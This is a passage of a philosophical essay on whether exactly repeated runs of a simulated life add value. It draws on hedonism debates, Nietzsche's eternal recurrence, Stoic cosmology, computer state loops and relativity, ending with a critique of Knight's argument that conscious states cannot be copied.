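Kent sees that the comparison with oranges fails but still finds it hard to believe that repeats are worth as much as new lives. A universe with a billion identical Alices seems to him less interesting, and less good to have created, than one with a billion different people. He also imagines someone promising him an extra year of life as an emulation. He might be glad of it, but if they also promised to repeat that year exactly in other emulations, his gratitude for the repeats would be "at best muted". Wei Dai similarly points out that we see little value in a universe that a misguided AI has filled with copies of one blissful mind.

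The intuition about a billion Alices compares them with other people, so it supports replication inferiority, not futility. It may also depend on imagining an observer who finds the universe dull, whereas Kent's thought experiment has no observers outside the simulation. The intuition about gratitude is more relevant because it compares a repeat with no repeat, but it has the same weakness as the cinema case. We are grateful for what we expect to have, and it is unclear whether somebody who expects one extra year should expect anything more when there are two identical ones.

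Kent reads Parfit's discussion of a person who divides into two successors as leaning towards futility, and so as some support for it. Parfit notes that the two later lives would together be twice as long as one, which might be a reason to prefer division. But he concludes that division is about as good as ordinary survival, without explaining why the extra years count for so little. I'm not convinced by Kent's reading, because Parfit's two successors live *different* lives. If doubling the years adds little even then, the explanation can't be that the second life repeats the first.

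Another reader of Wei Dai's essay argues that two copies of a book are not twice as important as one copy of an equally good book, and applies this to people. Suppose there are nine identical Bobs and one Alice, and eight of the ten have to die. It seems better to keep one Bob and Alice than to choose at random. In the sequential version, a computer has nine runs of Bob and one of Alice waiting, but only enough power for two. I agree that it should run each of them once. But on linear counting, any two runs are worth 20, so even a slight preference for variety is enough to justify that choice. It is harder to choose between three runs of Bob, worth 30, and one run each of Bob and Alice, worth 20. Anyone who still prefers one of each must either discount the repeats or think that variety is worth more than an entire life.

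Uniqueness might itself be valuable. Schwitzgebel observes that a second *Mona Lisa* would presumably make each one less valuable, and that if there were a billion, each would be worth little. He wonders whether this thought only reflects how scarcity raises market prices. But he is also drawn to the idea that it is good for there to be only one Confucius and only one Great Barrier Reef.

If uniqueness does matter, the second run oddly adds less value than any later run. Suppose that 3 of the 10 points for Alice's first run depend on its being the only one. A second run removes those 3 points and adds 7, for a total of 14. Each later run adds a full 7, because there is no uniqueness left to lose. If uniqueness accounted for 6 of the 10 points, two runs would be worth only 8, but three would be worth 12, so the programmers should run Alice either once or at least three times. The value of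 repeats would keep falling only if rarity mattered, which seems much closer to how we price paintings than to how we value people. The hundredth Alice would then make the others slightly less valuable by making them slightly more common.

Kent also mentions a sense of cosmic justice. Even if each run benefits Alice equally, it seems unfair to give her N lives and the other patients none. This is a strong reason to choose Bob, but it depends on Alice gaining from the repeats, since otherwise she wouldn't be getting more than her share. So the fairness argument can't support the view that repeats are futile, and it gives no reason to leave the computer idle when Alice is the only patient.

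Kent's continuity argument suggests that a discount for exact repeats should extend to near-identical lives, which would have consequences elsewhere in population ethics. Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion is that enough lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller number of very happy ones. Kent suggests that the lives barely worth living might all be drab in much the same way, in which case the discount could avoid the conclusion. But Robert Nozick also imagined a "utility monster" that gets so much more out of resources than people do that we ought to give it everything. The discount would strengthen the monster's claim, because people resemble one another and the monster is unique.

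### Do repeated pleasures make a life better?

Some philosophers think that repetition reduces the value of pleasure even within one ordinary life. In *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, Bramble (2016) defends hedonism, the view that only pleasures and pains make a life go well or badly for the person living it. A familiar objection uses Fred Feldman's character Porky, who lives in a pigsty and gets great pleasure from sex with the pigs. If only pleasure counts, it seems that a long enough life like Porky's could be better than a normal human life. Bramble replies that Porky's pleasures soon become more of the same. He argues that purely repeated pleasures, which bring nothing qualitatively new into a life, add nothing in themselves to how well that life goes as a whole.

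Bramble's view seems to imply that enjoying your coffee every morning has no value. Bramble has two answers. Many pleasures that seem identical contain something new, perhaps because you are drinking the coffee with a friend or have learned to appreciate it more. And a purely repeated pleasure can still be useful, since it may relax you or keep you going until a new pleasure comes along.

Neither answer shows that a second run of Alice adds value, because an exact re-run contains no new company and no deeper appreciation. Her coffee on Tuesday may lead to a pleasant conversation, but the same conversation took place on Monday. If both runs belong to one life, everything in the second is purely repeated, so Bramble's view implies that it adds nothing.

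The implications of Bramble's claim depend on whether both runs belong to one life. If Monday's Alice and Tuesday's Alice are the same person, the claim implies futility. If they are different people, it implies linear counting, because every pleasure is new to the person who feels it and the second run counts in full. It is strange for the answer to depend on this, since the pleasures are the same in both cases.

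*A Defense of Temporal Well-Being* (Bradley 2021) objects to letting total value depend on how we count people. Bradley imagines someone who has 10 units of pleasure and then splits into two people, who have 10 units each. On one theory of identity, there were two overlapping people all along. If whole lives are the basic bearers of value, each life is worth 20 and the total is 40, which counts the early pleasure twice. Bradley finds 30 more plausible. Now suppose Alice's first 21 years were worth 10 and each of her two emulated runs is worth 10. The total is 40 if we treat the runs as parts of two overlapping lives, 30 if we add up the separate pleasures, and 20 if we treat the runs as parts of one life in which repeats count for nothing. Bradley thinks we should start from particular pleasures and pains, because then we needn't settle who has them. In the simplest version of this approach,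 we add them up, which leads to linear counting.

In *Avoiding the Swine*, Choi presses a related objection by Willem van der Deijl. If pleasure and pain are all that matter, why should only some pleasures and pains matter? Bramble answers that hedonists can consider more than the amount of pleasure, as long as nothing benefits or harms a person without affecting her experience. That makes his view consistent but doesn't explain why newness should matter.

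In *Non-Repeatable Hedonism Is False*, Timmerman and Pereira (2019) present a dilemma that depends on whether the rule about repetition also applies to pain. If it doesn't, pleasures and pains affect well-being in implausibly different ways, and the view is a bad guide to making a life go well. If it does, a life of eternal pleasure can be no better for someone than a life of eternal suffering.

Suppose each of Alice's runs contains pleasures worth 12 and pains worth −2, so the first run is worth 10. If repeated pleasures count for nothing but repeated pains count in full, every repeat subtracts 2. The totals after one, two and three runs are then 10, 8 and 6, as in the loss-of-value row of the table. Rerunning a happy life would make things worse because it contained a few minor pains. If repeated pains count for nothing either, the total stays at 10. But then a thousand repeats of Alice's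 worst hour would be no worse for her than a thousand repeats of her best one, if she had already had both.

Timmerman and Pereira argue that the only way to avoid the problem is to give up the rule about repetition. That would remove what is distinctive about Bramble's hedonism, along with its answer to the objection that a larger quantity of base pleasure should not outweigh a slightly smaller quantity of higher pleasure.

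Bramble doesn't discuss the dilemma in *Passé Pains*, but he accepts that the rule applies to pain as well. A frequent flyer no longer minds turbulence, although it still feels unpleasant, and a sage who has suffered a great deal may be indifferent to more of the same. Bramble argues that they are right not to mind, because a pain that only repeats earlier pain no longer makes their lives worse. If this seems absurd for severe suffering, he suspects that we are imagining suffering that changes, such as by turning into deeper despair. He thinks the misery of animals in factory farms, for example, probably does get worse in new ways.

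He also clarifies that two identical pains make you worse off because your life as a whole contains some pain of that kind. Strictly speaking, it isn't true that the first pain harms you and the second doesn't. In Alice's case, we needn't claim that her headache was bad on Monday and harmless on Tuesday, so the view avoids the odd switching that made the first-run version of Unification hard to believe.

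Bramble's view can still apply when the person has no memory of the earlier experience, because it distinguishes being bored by an experience from the experience's being "objectively boring", which depends only on what has already happened in the person's life. But the missing memories remove most of the evidence for the view. We are inclined to agree about the frequent flyer because the flyer no longer minds, whereas Alice minds her headache as much on Tuesday as she did on Monday. If a traveller with amnesia were terrified by turbulence on every flight, few of us would tell her that the hundredth flight was harmless. An exact re-run also rules out growing despair by definition, so Bramble can't use despair to explain why a thousand repeats of a terrible hour seem worse than one. I think the view is weakest for exact repeats, which is also where it would support futility most directly.

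### One run for certain or a small chance of a hundred

In Wei Dai's main thought experiment, we all live in a simulation, and 100 identical copies of it are running side by side. The organisation that maintains them has almost run out of money. It can keep just one copy, or gamble on a 1% chance of keeping all 100 and a 99% chance of losing them all. The organisation is utilitarian and indifferent between the two. Wei Dai would keep one copy for certain and guesses that most people would agree. That preference suggests that extra copies add little as long as one survives.

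In a sequential version, the programmers can pay for one run of Alice or enter a lottery with a 1% chance of winning enough for 100 runs in a row. If they lose, they can't run her at all. A reader who preferred the gamble in the original case objected that the safe option was certain to kill 99 beings. This version avoids that complication because no run has started yet. The safe option ends no life early and only means that 99 further runs never begin.

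The safe option is worth 10. To find the expected value of the lottery, we multiply the value of 100 runs by 1%:

| Valuation | Value of 100 runs | Expected value of the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Equal value | 10 | 0.1 |
| Linear value | 1,000 | 10 |
| Diminishing returns: each run adds half as much | just under 20 | 0.2 |
| Diminishing returns: the nth run adds 10/n | 51.9 | 0.52 |
| Loss of value: each repeat takes away 2 | −188 | −1.88 |

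Only people who think every run adds the same value should be indifferent between the safe option and the gamble, so a preference for the safe option seems to be evidence that we discount repeats. One reader pointed out that this preference could also come from risk aversion. Another replied that people are usually cautious with money because the first $100 is worth more to them than the last. Explaining caution about runs in the same way would assume that the first run is worth more than the hundredth, which is the question at issue. That is a good reply to one kind of risk aversion, but someone could value every run equally and still care a great deal about making sure that *something* good happens.

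We can separate the two explanations by changing the prize. Suppose the lottery offers a 1% chance of running 100 different patients once each, against one patient for certain. This removes the repeats, so anyone who still prefers the safe option must have another reason. If you would gamble for the 100 patients but not for 100 runs of Alice, you are probably discounting repeats. If you would refuse both gambles equally firmly, your caution explains the choice. I suspect many people would refuse both, which would make the original example weaker evidence that they discount repeats than it appears.

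Another reader suggested supposing instead that somebody else is certain to keep 50 more copies running, which makes indifference seem more reasonable. In the sequential version, a second laboratory is sure to run Alice 50 times. But this case doesn't tell us which explanation is right. People who think that only the first run counts no longer care what happens, because that run is guaranteed. Risk-averse people also have much less to fear, because they can't end up with nothing.

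A partial belief in Unification could also explain the preference, as Wei Dai suggests in the comments. Suppose you accept linear value for separate experiences but think there is a 10% chance that identical runs produce only one experience. One hundred runs then have an expected value of 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 10 = 901, which makes the lottery worth 9.01. The safe option is worth 10, so it is better even though you don't discount repeated experiences at all. A 1% chance would still lower the lottery's value to 9.90. Any doubt is enough to favor the safe option, because the odds in the example make the two options exactly equal under linear counting.

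A case without a gamble is simpler. Suppose the programmers have already run Alice's happy life once and, for a trivial cost, can run it again on Tuesday with guaranteed success. Risk aversion gives them no reason to refuse. Anyone who thinks Tuesday's run would be a second experience but sees no point in paying for it really is discounting the repeat.

### Counting re-runs in population estimates

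The same choices affect predictions of how many artificial minds there will be. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* gives speculative estimates of hundreds of millions by the early 2030s and perhaps billions by 2050. A "digital mind" here is a system with enough visible traits, such as stable goals and a coherent personality, to be a natural candidate for moral concern, whether or not it is conscious. Forecasters can count computations or individuals, and these estimates are mainly counts of individuals, distinguished by the roles they fill. One model that provides virtual friends to a hundred users therefore counts as a hundred minds.

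The report acknowledges that it is hard to count individuals that engineers can clone, fork or move between machines. Exact re-runs make this harder. If a virtual friend relives the same conversation overnight, it still fills one role and presumably counts once. Alice runs on an isolated computer and has no role in the host world, so counting by role offers no obvious way to count even her first run.

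Suppose a laboratory creates 1,000 simulated people and runs each of them 100 times, using the same amount of computing for every run. Counting computations gives 100,000 lives' worth of activity, while counting individuals gives 1,000. Multiplying the first figure by the value of an average life assumes that each repeat adds as much value as the first run (linear value), while using the second assumes that repeats add nothing (equal value). If repeats have diminishing returns, the total lies in between. It is about 2,000 lives' worth if each run adds half as much as the one before, or about 5,190 if the nth run adds 1/n as much as the first. The difference could matter in practice because researchers often have reason to repeat simulations, and *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* identifies participants in simulations as one of the two main contributors to the expected number of digital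 minds.

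## What does the idea of eternal recurrence show?

Philosophers asked what it would mean to repeat a whole life long before anyone thought of restarting a simulated one. The best-known version of the question is in section 341 of Nietzsche's *The Gay Science* (1882), "The heaviest weight". A demon comes to you at your loneliest and says that you will have to live your life again innumerable times. Every joy, pain and thought will return in the same order, along with the spider and the moonlight you see at that moment. Nietzsche asks whether you would curse the demon or call him a god.

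The demon says there will be nothing new in any of these lives, so you can't remember an earlier cycle, just as Alice can't remember Monday's run during Tuesday's.

### A test of attitude and a sum of value

Nietzsche adds that if this thought took hold of you, the question "Do you want this again and innumerable times again?" would weigh on everything you did. Used this way, recurrence tests how you feel about your life, and the test works even if nothing ever recurs. The sociologist Georg Simmel (1907), in *Die Moral der Vornehmheit*, a lecture on Nietzsche's ethics, compared the test with Kant's. Kant asks whether you could want everybody to act on your principle, which repeats an action across a society, whereas Nietzsche repeats it along one person's timeline. Simmel likened the repetition to a magnifying glass because it makes the action's importance easier to see without changing the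 action.

Repetition might also multiply the value of a life. In *Nietzsche on the Eternal Recurrence*, Sinhababu argues that Nietzsche saw this from the start. In a note from August 1881, which he probably wrote within hours of first having the idea, Nietzsche says that joy would have to exceed suffering overall, or annihilation would be better. Endless cycles are infinitely good or infinitely bad, depending on whether a single cycle contains more joy or more suffering.

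A person's response to the test may not match the total value of the repeated runs. Suppose that each of Alice's runs contains pleasures worth 12 and pains worth −2. Five runs contain pleasures worth 60 and pains worth −10, so the ratio is still six to one. Paul Katsafanas, whom Sinhababu discusses, concludes from such reasoning that recurrence shouldn't change whether we say yes or no to existence. Sinhababu replies that the ratio determines whether we should prefer existence and the total determines how strongly. But this is right only if repeats add up, and the test can't show that they do. Alice might long to live her life again because she loves it. A defender of replication futility can agree that her life is wonderful and still think that one run contains all its value. She might also fail the test because repetition sounds dreary to her, although no run would feel dreary while she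 was living it.

Sinhababu also suggests that recurrence might be a reason to prefer a short, wonderful life to a longer one whose pleasures are less concentrated. Similarly, if the programmers accept linear counting and have a fixed amount of computer time, they could do more good by repeating the best part of a life than by running the whole life once. Suppose Alice's simulated life lasts 60 years and is worth 10, and her best year is worth 1. Running that year 60 times would take as long as running the whole life once and would be worth 60. People who find this absurd may think a life is worth more than the sum of its years, or they may be discounting the repeats.

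### Does a repeat matter to the person who lives it?

Simmel thought that actual recurrence would mean nothing to the people who lived through it. Having an experience a second time can matter a great deal to you, but only because you remember the first time and it has changed you. If you were in exactly the state you were in before the first time, you would react exactly as you did then, and the repetition couldn't make any difference to you. Simmel argued that the same is true of a whole life, because a later life that contained any sign of the earlier one wouldn't be an exact repeat.

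Simmel also thought that the person who returns is somebody else with all your qualities and experiences. If infinite space contained many worlds exactly like this one, you wouldn't say that you lived in all of them, and he thought the same was true of worlds that follow one another in time.

Ivan Soll reached a similar conclusion in 1973. In a passage that Sinhababu quotes, he wrote that the prospect of endlessly repeating the pleasures and pains of one's life should be a matter of "complete indifference". Loeb (2010), in *The eternal recurrence of the same*, complained that Nietzsche scholars still had no satisfactory answer to people who claimed to refute the doctrine, and that even Nietzsche's admirers had made concessions since Simmel.

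Simmel is right that nothing accumulates. Tuesday's Alice is no wiser or more tired than Monday's, and has no more memories. But a good experience doesn't have to add to an earlier one in somebody's memory to be worth having. Alice never hears of Bob, so his happiness means nothing to her, but most people would still count it. Simmel's second claim even supports counting repeats. If Monday's Alice doesn't return on Tuesday, then Tuesday's run is the life of somebody else, who has had none of these pleasures before. Monday's Alice could reasonably be indifferent to that life for her own sake, but it doesn't follow that the programmers should be indifferent to it too.

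Simmel allowed that recurrence would mean something to an observer who holds all the repetitions in mind at once. The programmers of a simulation are in that position, though nobody in Nietzsche's universe is. Simmel's reason for indifference, that the person inside can't tell, therefore doesn't apply to the programmers, who have to decide whether to run the simulation again. This doesn't prove that a repeat has value, since an observer can notice a repetition and think it pointless.

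Sinhababu replies to Soll that each cycle is lived in full. If a happy day improves your life, a second identical day should improve it too, and since you won't remember the first, the second will seem just as new. He also compares recurrence to heaven and hell, which would matter enormously even if they left your life on earth unchanged. This comparison requires the returning person to be you, because it concerns what you get out of your total existence. His argument that each cycle is lived in full doesn't need that assumption, since an experience can be good for whoever has it.

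### Can the thought matter if the fact does not?

Simmel accepted that the *thought* of recurrence can change how people live. But whoever has this thought in one cycle has it at the same point in every other cycle, so he concluded that the actual repetitions add nothing to the thought's effect. If Alice became braver because she believed her life would run many times, she would be just as brave if the programmers ran it only once.

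Kent's thought experiment rules out such beliefs, but suppose the programmers drop this condition and leave Alice a note. The note must be the same in every run, or the runs won't be exact repeats. The demon can truthfully say "you will live this again" in every cycle because the cycles never end. If the programmers plan five runs, a note with those words would be true in the first four and false in the fifth. The note "This life runs five times" would be true in all five, but Alice couldn't tell from it which run she is in.

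Scholars have had a similar argument about the whole universe. Jenkins (2012) reports in *Time and Personal Identity in Nietzsche's Theory of Eternal Recurrence* that Arthur Danto thought nobody could find evidence of recurrence, because the discovery would make that cycle differ from the others. Loeb answered that people could make the same discovery in every cycle. That seems correct, and Alice's note is an example. She could learn that her life repeats, but not whether this was the first time.

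### The returning Socrates

The Stoics, an ancient Greek school, taught that the world periodically ends in fire and forms again. They believed that prior causes determine every event and that the fire contains the plan of the world as a seed contains the plan of a plant, so the same world grows back each time. Schapiro (2026), in *Eternal Recurrence and the Identity of Indiscernibles*, quotes a report by the ancient writer Nemesius that there will again be a Socrates and a Plato, with the same friends and fellow citizens, and that the same things will happen to them.

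It is unclear whether the returning Socrates is the same man or a different but indistinguishable one. Some ancient commentators modified the doctrine by allowing small differences, but then his life is no longer an exact repeat. Jenkins notes that the Roman poet Lucretius similarly asked whether a person would return if the particles that once composed him came back together. Lucretius stressed that we keep no memory of the earlier time and that our existence was interrupted.

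Eudemus of Rhodes, a pupil of Aristotle, distinguished two kinds of return. Summer returns each year only in the sense that one summer resembles another. But the Pythagoreans, he said, believed that numerically the same things return, so that he would again be talking to the same seated listeners with the same stick in his hand. If they were right, he thought, it is plausible that the same *time* returns as well.

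### Many cycles or one circle?

Eudemus's remark becomes a problem for recurrence if we accept the identity of indiscernibles, the principle that if x and y have all the same properties, they are one thing. The Stoics accepted this principle, and their critics asked whether they seriously believed that no two grains of wheat had ever been exactly alike.

Suppose the whole universe repeats exactly. In an example Schapiro borrows from Ricardo Salles, the battle of Austerlitz takes place on 2 December 1805 in every cycle. If time is only a measure of changes in the world, as Schapiro thinks the Stoics believed, nothing outside the cycles gives the battles in two cycles different dates. The two battles then share all their properties, including their times, so they are one battle. The same reasoning applies to everything else in the two cycles, so the supposed cycles are a single history whose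 end joins its beginning.

Jenkins illustrates this with a universe that has only five states and passes through them in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 1, 2 and so on. If times are just relations between states, we can arrange all the states around a circle. State 4 then comes both before and after state 1, just as Kenya is both east and west of Ecuador. The very same Socrates can then return, but this undermines the claim that he lives *again*. If you asked the demon when your life would recur, he would have to say that it was happening now. Bergström's *Death and eternal recurrence* discusses the philosopher J. R. Lucas, who likewise held that cyclic time would contain the very same event only once.

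There are several ways to distinguish the cycles. Bergström points out that if time exists independently of events and runs in a straight line, the cycles differ in when they occur. Schapiro suggests that the divine mind recognises each passage from one world to the next, which puts the worlds in order. This develops A. A. Long's comparison with a god who watches the same film repeatedly. Schwitzgebel's unique tags are also meant to distinguish the cycles.

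Alice's runs, by contrast, differ in their relations to the host world. Monday's run happens before Tuesday's on the host world's clock, and they differ in many other ways, such as the weather and the reading on the electricity meter. The identity of indiscernibles therefore doesn't imply that they are one run. If the principle ignored these relations and counted only what happens inside the simulation, it would also imply that two perfectly similar coins at opposite ends of a table are one coin. Even if the entire host world recurred, and all its cycles were really one circle, that circle would contain both Monday's run and Tuesday's.

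Supporters of the dateless version of Unification will accept that the runs have different dates but deny that the experiences do. They need a separate premise about experience to support this. The argument for circular time doesn't supply one, because it works only if nothing exists outside the repeating world.

### When a computer must repeat itself

In an unpublished note of 1888, Nietzsche argued that the universe really must recur. He reasoned that it contains a finite amount of force, which can combine in only so many ways, so every combination must come back if time is infinite. As Sinhababu says, astronomical evidence that the universe will expand forever now counts against this argument, but much of it holds for digital computers.

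A deterministic machine with finite memory and no varying input must eventually loop if it keeps running. If it has n bits of memory, counting everything that affects what it does next, it has 2ⁿ possible states. After 2ⁿ steps it has been in 2ⁿ + 1 states, counting the one it started in, so at least one state must have occurred twice. Each state has only one possible successor, so the machine must repeat the sequence of states between those two occurrences for as long as it runs.

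If we fix the input of the three-bit machine permanently at 0 or at 1, its eight states divide into these loops:

| Input fixed at | Loops |
|---|---|
| 0 | 101 → 011 → 110 → 101 |
| 0 | 001 → 010 → 100 → 001 |
| 0 | 000 → 000 |
| 0 | 111 → 111 |
| 1 | 000 → 001 → 011 → 111 → 110 → 100 → 000 |
| 1 | 101 → 010 → 101 |

The machine always returns to its starting state, but other machines may not. If we change the rule so that the new bit is always 0, the machine goes from 101 through 010 and 100 to 000 and stays there. Similarly, a simulated world could contain Alice's childhood once and then repeat a later part of her life. Bergström describes the philosopher Anders Wedberg's version of Nietzsche's argument, which rules this out by assuming that time has no first moment. A computer's run has a first moment, so it can enter a loop that never leads back to its starting state.

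Simmel showed that having a finite number of parts does not guarantee recurrence. He imagined three wheels on one axle, each with a mark on its rim, and the marks start in line. The second wheel turns at twice the speed of the first, and the third at 1/π times that of the first. The first two marks return to the starting line together only when the first wheel has made a whole number of turns. The third wheel has then made that number divided by π, which is never a whole number, so the three marks never line up there again.

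A digital computer can't reproduce this example exactly, because it stores only a limited number of digits. If it rounds 1/π to 0.318, all three marks return to their starting positions after 500 turns of the first wheel, when the third has made exactly 159. Even with the exact value of 1/π, Simmel's wheels come very close to repeating. After 355 turns of the first wheel, the third is about a hundred-thousandth of a turn from its starting position. If Kent is right that tiny differences can't matter much to value, this near miss should count as almost an exact repeat.

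In practice, a large program may never run long enough that it has to repeat a state. Just 300 bits have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A program can loop much sooner, but even a simple counter can prevent this. If a 64-bit counter goes up by one at each step and the computer takes a billion steps a second, no complete state can recur for about 585 years. Alice's simulated life could start over many times in that period. Strictly, these would not be exact re-runs, because the counter would differ, even if nothing she experienced depended on it.

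### Loops and restarts

Suppose that Alice's whole simulated universe does loop, so that its last state leads directly to its first. Schapiro reports Jonathan Barnes's objection that in circular time one cycle can't cause the next, because neither comes before the other. The simulation doesn't have this problem, because the host world's clock puts the cycles in order. Simulated time is circular while host time is linear, much as in Long's picture of the god and the film.

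In a loop, each lap causes the next without intervention, whereas in a restart the programmers restore the first state. The computer passes through the same states either way, so Alice's experience should be the same, and it is hard to see why a second lap would be worth more or less than a second run. But how the second life begins might affect whose life it is. If an unbroken chain of causes is enough to make somebody the same person, the second lap might continue the first Alice's life while a restart began a new one. Bramble's view would then count the restart in full and the lap not at all, merely because a programmer rather than the computer had restored the first state.

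The difference between a rerun and a loop matters more for what the programmers have to decide. They must act to start another run, whereas a loop will repeat unless they stop it. A loop may also be harder to stop without interrupting somebody. If its last state leads straight into a scene with people in it, the loop has no natural gap, and any of its states could equally be called the beginning.

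### If the demon spoke about somebody else

The demon's news is exciting or terrible largely because it concerns *your* life. But Schwitzgebel argues that an exact duplicate of you in the distant future would probably not be you, just as a duplicate on another planet wouldn't be. If he is right, you have no reason to look forward to its pleasures as your own, and Alice may likewise have no selfish reason to welcome Tuesday's run.

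The demon also promises innumerable repetitions, and our reactions to endless repetition are a poor guide to the value of a single repeat. The demon's news might delight both someone who thinks endless repetition is worth only twice as much as one life and someone who thinks it is infinitely good.

A better test for the programmers is to imagine the demon talking about a stranger. He says that a woman who died long ago had a happy life, and that exactly the same life will happen again, somewhere you will never see. You gain nothing from the repeat, so if you are glad, you think it makes the world better. If you feel nothing, you may think once was enough, or you may care little about distant strangers. As with the lottery, you can find out which by replacing the repeat with an equally happy life for a different woman.

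In his note of August 1881, Nietzsche thought that we would have to weigh the past of all humankind, and that its endless return would be a heavy burden for anyone who sympathised with the people in it. To avoid being overwhelmed, he wrote, our compassion must not be great. If the demon's news makes their suffering seem worse, we are treating its repetition as further harm to other people. A defender of futility could say that a sympathetic person is really horrified that the suffering happened at all, but we already knew that it had happened.

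## Does it matter that the runs are separated by time and not by space?

Most arguments about identical minds concern copies that exist at the same time in different places. They apply to Alice's Monday and Tuesday runs only if separation in time affects value the same way separation in space does.

Kent looks for reasons to prefer one arrangement to the other. His thought experiment rules out the risk that a catastrophe will interrupt a long series, which also removes a common reason for wanting good things sooner. A contributor to the online discussion *utilitarianism and relativity realism* points out that every second of delay is another chance for something unexpected to happen, so we can prefer to cure cancer now without caring more about the present as such. We may also care more about people who share our memories and attitudes, which could favour present lives over those of remote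 descendants. But Alice is our contemporary, and her emulation starts with the same memories whether it runs tomorrow or in a thousand years.

Without those reasons, Kent finds no justification for preferring either arrangement. That leaves others to supply one, but doesn't prove that none exists. He tries to establish more with his argument from relativity.

### Two runs with no fixed order

Kent only sketches this argument, in two footnotes, so these numbers are illustrative. Suppose two computers are four light-hours apart, about the distance from the Sun to Neptune. Each runs the same hour of Alice's life, and the second starts two hours after the first. To anyone at rest relative to the computers, the runs are in series, with an hour's gap between them.

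Now suppose an observer travels from the first computer toward the second at a speed v, measured as a fraction of the speed of light. If an event happens at time t (in hours) and distance x (in light-hours), special relativity gives its time for this observer as

t′ = (t − vx) / √(1 − v²)

The first run starts at t = 0 and x = 0, so t′ is also 0. The second starts at t = 2 and x = 4. At half the speed of light, t − vx is 2 − 0.5 × 4 = 0, so the runs start together. A faster observer finds that the second computer's run finishes before the first computer's run begins:

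| Observer's speed | First computer's run (hours) | Second computer's run (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| At rest | 0 to 1 | 2 to 3 |
| 50% of the speed of light | 0 to 1.15 | 0 to 1.15 |
| 80% of the speed of light | 0 to 1.67 | −2 to −0.33 |

The three descriptions differ even after each observer has allowed for the time light takes to arrive. According to relativity, all three are equally correct.

This can happen because the runs are *spacelike* separated, which means that light could not get from one to the other. A signal from the first computer takes four hours to reach the second, and the second run ends after three. If something slower than light could travel between two events, they are *timelike* separated, and all observers agree on which came first.

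If serial runs were worth less than parallel ones, the value of a spacelike pair (two runs too far apart for light to get from one to the other) would depend on how fast an observer was moving past it. *Infinite, invariant, impartial consequentialism*, an abstract about comparing infinite universes, treats a similar result as absurd, and as plausibly worse than giving up consequentialism (the view that we should judge actions by their outcomes). Anyone who agrees must conclude that running in series can't by itself change the value of such a pair.

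But Monday's and Tuesday's runs take place on the same computer, so they are timelike separated, and all observers agree that Monday's came first. Someone could therefore accept relativity and still say that order matters when it is the same for every observer.

Kent has a further argument against this view. An event's future light cone contains every place and time that light or anything slower could reach from it. If the second computer starts a second less than four hours after the first, Alice's taste of the peach there is just outside the light cone of her earlier taste. If it starts a second more than four hours after, the taste is just inside. Kent asks whether such a small change in timing can matter. If spacelike runs share one set of experiences and timelike runs don't, the experiences would have to split in two when a run crossed the light cone, and merge again if it crossed back.

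This is a good argument against an abrupt change in value, but someone could propose a gradual one. *Moral relativity*, an online essay, considers discounting events by a measure that combines distance in time and space, so that one can cancel the other. Polaris is 440 light-years away, so events there in 2464 would matter as much as events on Earth today. In Alice's case, a run that starts exactly four hours later on the far computer gets no discount. One that starts five hours later there gets the same discount as one that starts three hours later on the near computer, because √(5² − 4²) = 3. The discount grows smoothly from zero at the light cone, so Kent's small move would hardly change the value. The rule is consistent, but it's hard to see why moving a computer farther away should make the life on it more valuable.

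We can use this thought to extend Kent's argument to runs on one machine. Suppose each run lasts an hour and Tuesday's starts 24 hours after Monday's. If Tuesday's run were moved to an identical computer 30 light-hours away, with its date unchanged, the runs would be spacelike separated, and an observer moving at 80% of the speed of light would find that they start together. If moving an isolated run to another place doesn't change its value, and value doesn't depend on the observer, Tuesday's run was worth as much on the original machine as it would be in parallel with Monday's. To avoid this conclusion, a defender of fixed order must say that the move itself changes the value, although nothing Alice thinks or feels would be different.

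### Knight's argument that nobody can repeat a conscious state

Andrew Knight uses relativity to argue that no computer program is conscious. If he is right, there are no conscious simulations to repeat.

Knight (2020), in *Relativistic Implications for Physical Copies of Conscious States*, derives a contradiction from two assumptions, which he calls Supervenience and Copiability. Supervenience is the assumption that a certain physical state is enough to produce a particular person's conscious state, and that the same person has whatever experiences follow as that physical state develops. Copiability is the assumption that someone can produce the same physical state elsewhere in space or time without preventing other copies from developing.

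Suppose there are two distant copies of Alice's state, and one goes on to see a red flash while the other sees a green one. Knight asks whether Alice experiences neither flash, both, or only one. He says it can't be neither, because each copy is enough to produce her. It can't be both, because what she experiences in one place would then depend on events too far away to affect it. And it can't be only one, because nothing in nature determines which copy it would be. It couldn't be determined by which copy is earlier, for example, since observers disagree about that.

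Knight argues that if the copies exist at different times, the earlier Alice's experience would have to depend on whether somebody makes another copy later, which would require causes to work backwards in time. He concludes that nobody can copy or repeat a conscious state. Since anyone can copy a program and run it again, he also concludes that no program can produce a conscious state.

Knight's argument applies to Alice even though exact re-runs always develop identically. He accepts that there is no contradiction as long as the copies do so, but he thinks two instances of a conscious state can't both exist if they *could* develop differently, and the programmers could have given Tuesday's run other inputs.

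The weak step is the claim that Alice can't experience both flashes. If she has two successors, one sees red and the other sees green, and each experience depends only on what happens nearby. Knight's assumptions rule this out because they make both successors the same person as the original Alice, and so as each other. But that is a puzzle about identity, much like the one Pruss raised about diverging brains, and it would arise even if light travelled infinitely fast.

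Knight defends his view of identity by arguing that science depends on it. He says a scientist has to prepare an experiment, perform it and analyse the data, and couldn't trust the result without expecting to be the same person throughout. But it seems enough for the person who analyses the data to have reliable memories and records of the preparation, which each of Alice's successors would have.

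He also argues, as a fallback, that if no physical state fixes who a person is, nobody can copy *that person's* conscious state. This follows from his definition, on which two people can never have the same conscious state. But it doesn't rule out programmers producing somebody else with exactly similar experiences. Tuesday's pains could be as bad as Monday's even if they belonged to a different person, so the fallback doesn't show that programs can't be conscious.

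Two identical experiences can each feel present without occurring at the same time, just as two callers can each say "I am here" from different places. This also casts doubt on Knight's argument that Alice must experience the earlier and later copies of a state as simultaneous because each feels as if it is happening now.

Knight (2019), in *Killing Science Fiction*, makes an earlier argument that doesn't rely on relativity. A quantum measurement leaves lasting traces, so he argues that a physical state carries its whole history and nobody can create it from scratch. He extends this to conscious states. The claim about physical states may be right for a computer together with everything it has ever affected, including the heat it has given off. But the computer's memory can reach the same contents by different routes, as the three-bit machine did when it reached 011. If Alice's experience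 depends only on the computation, traces outside the computation don't matter. Knight would deny that premise, but he needs to prove it false.

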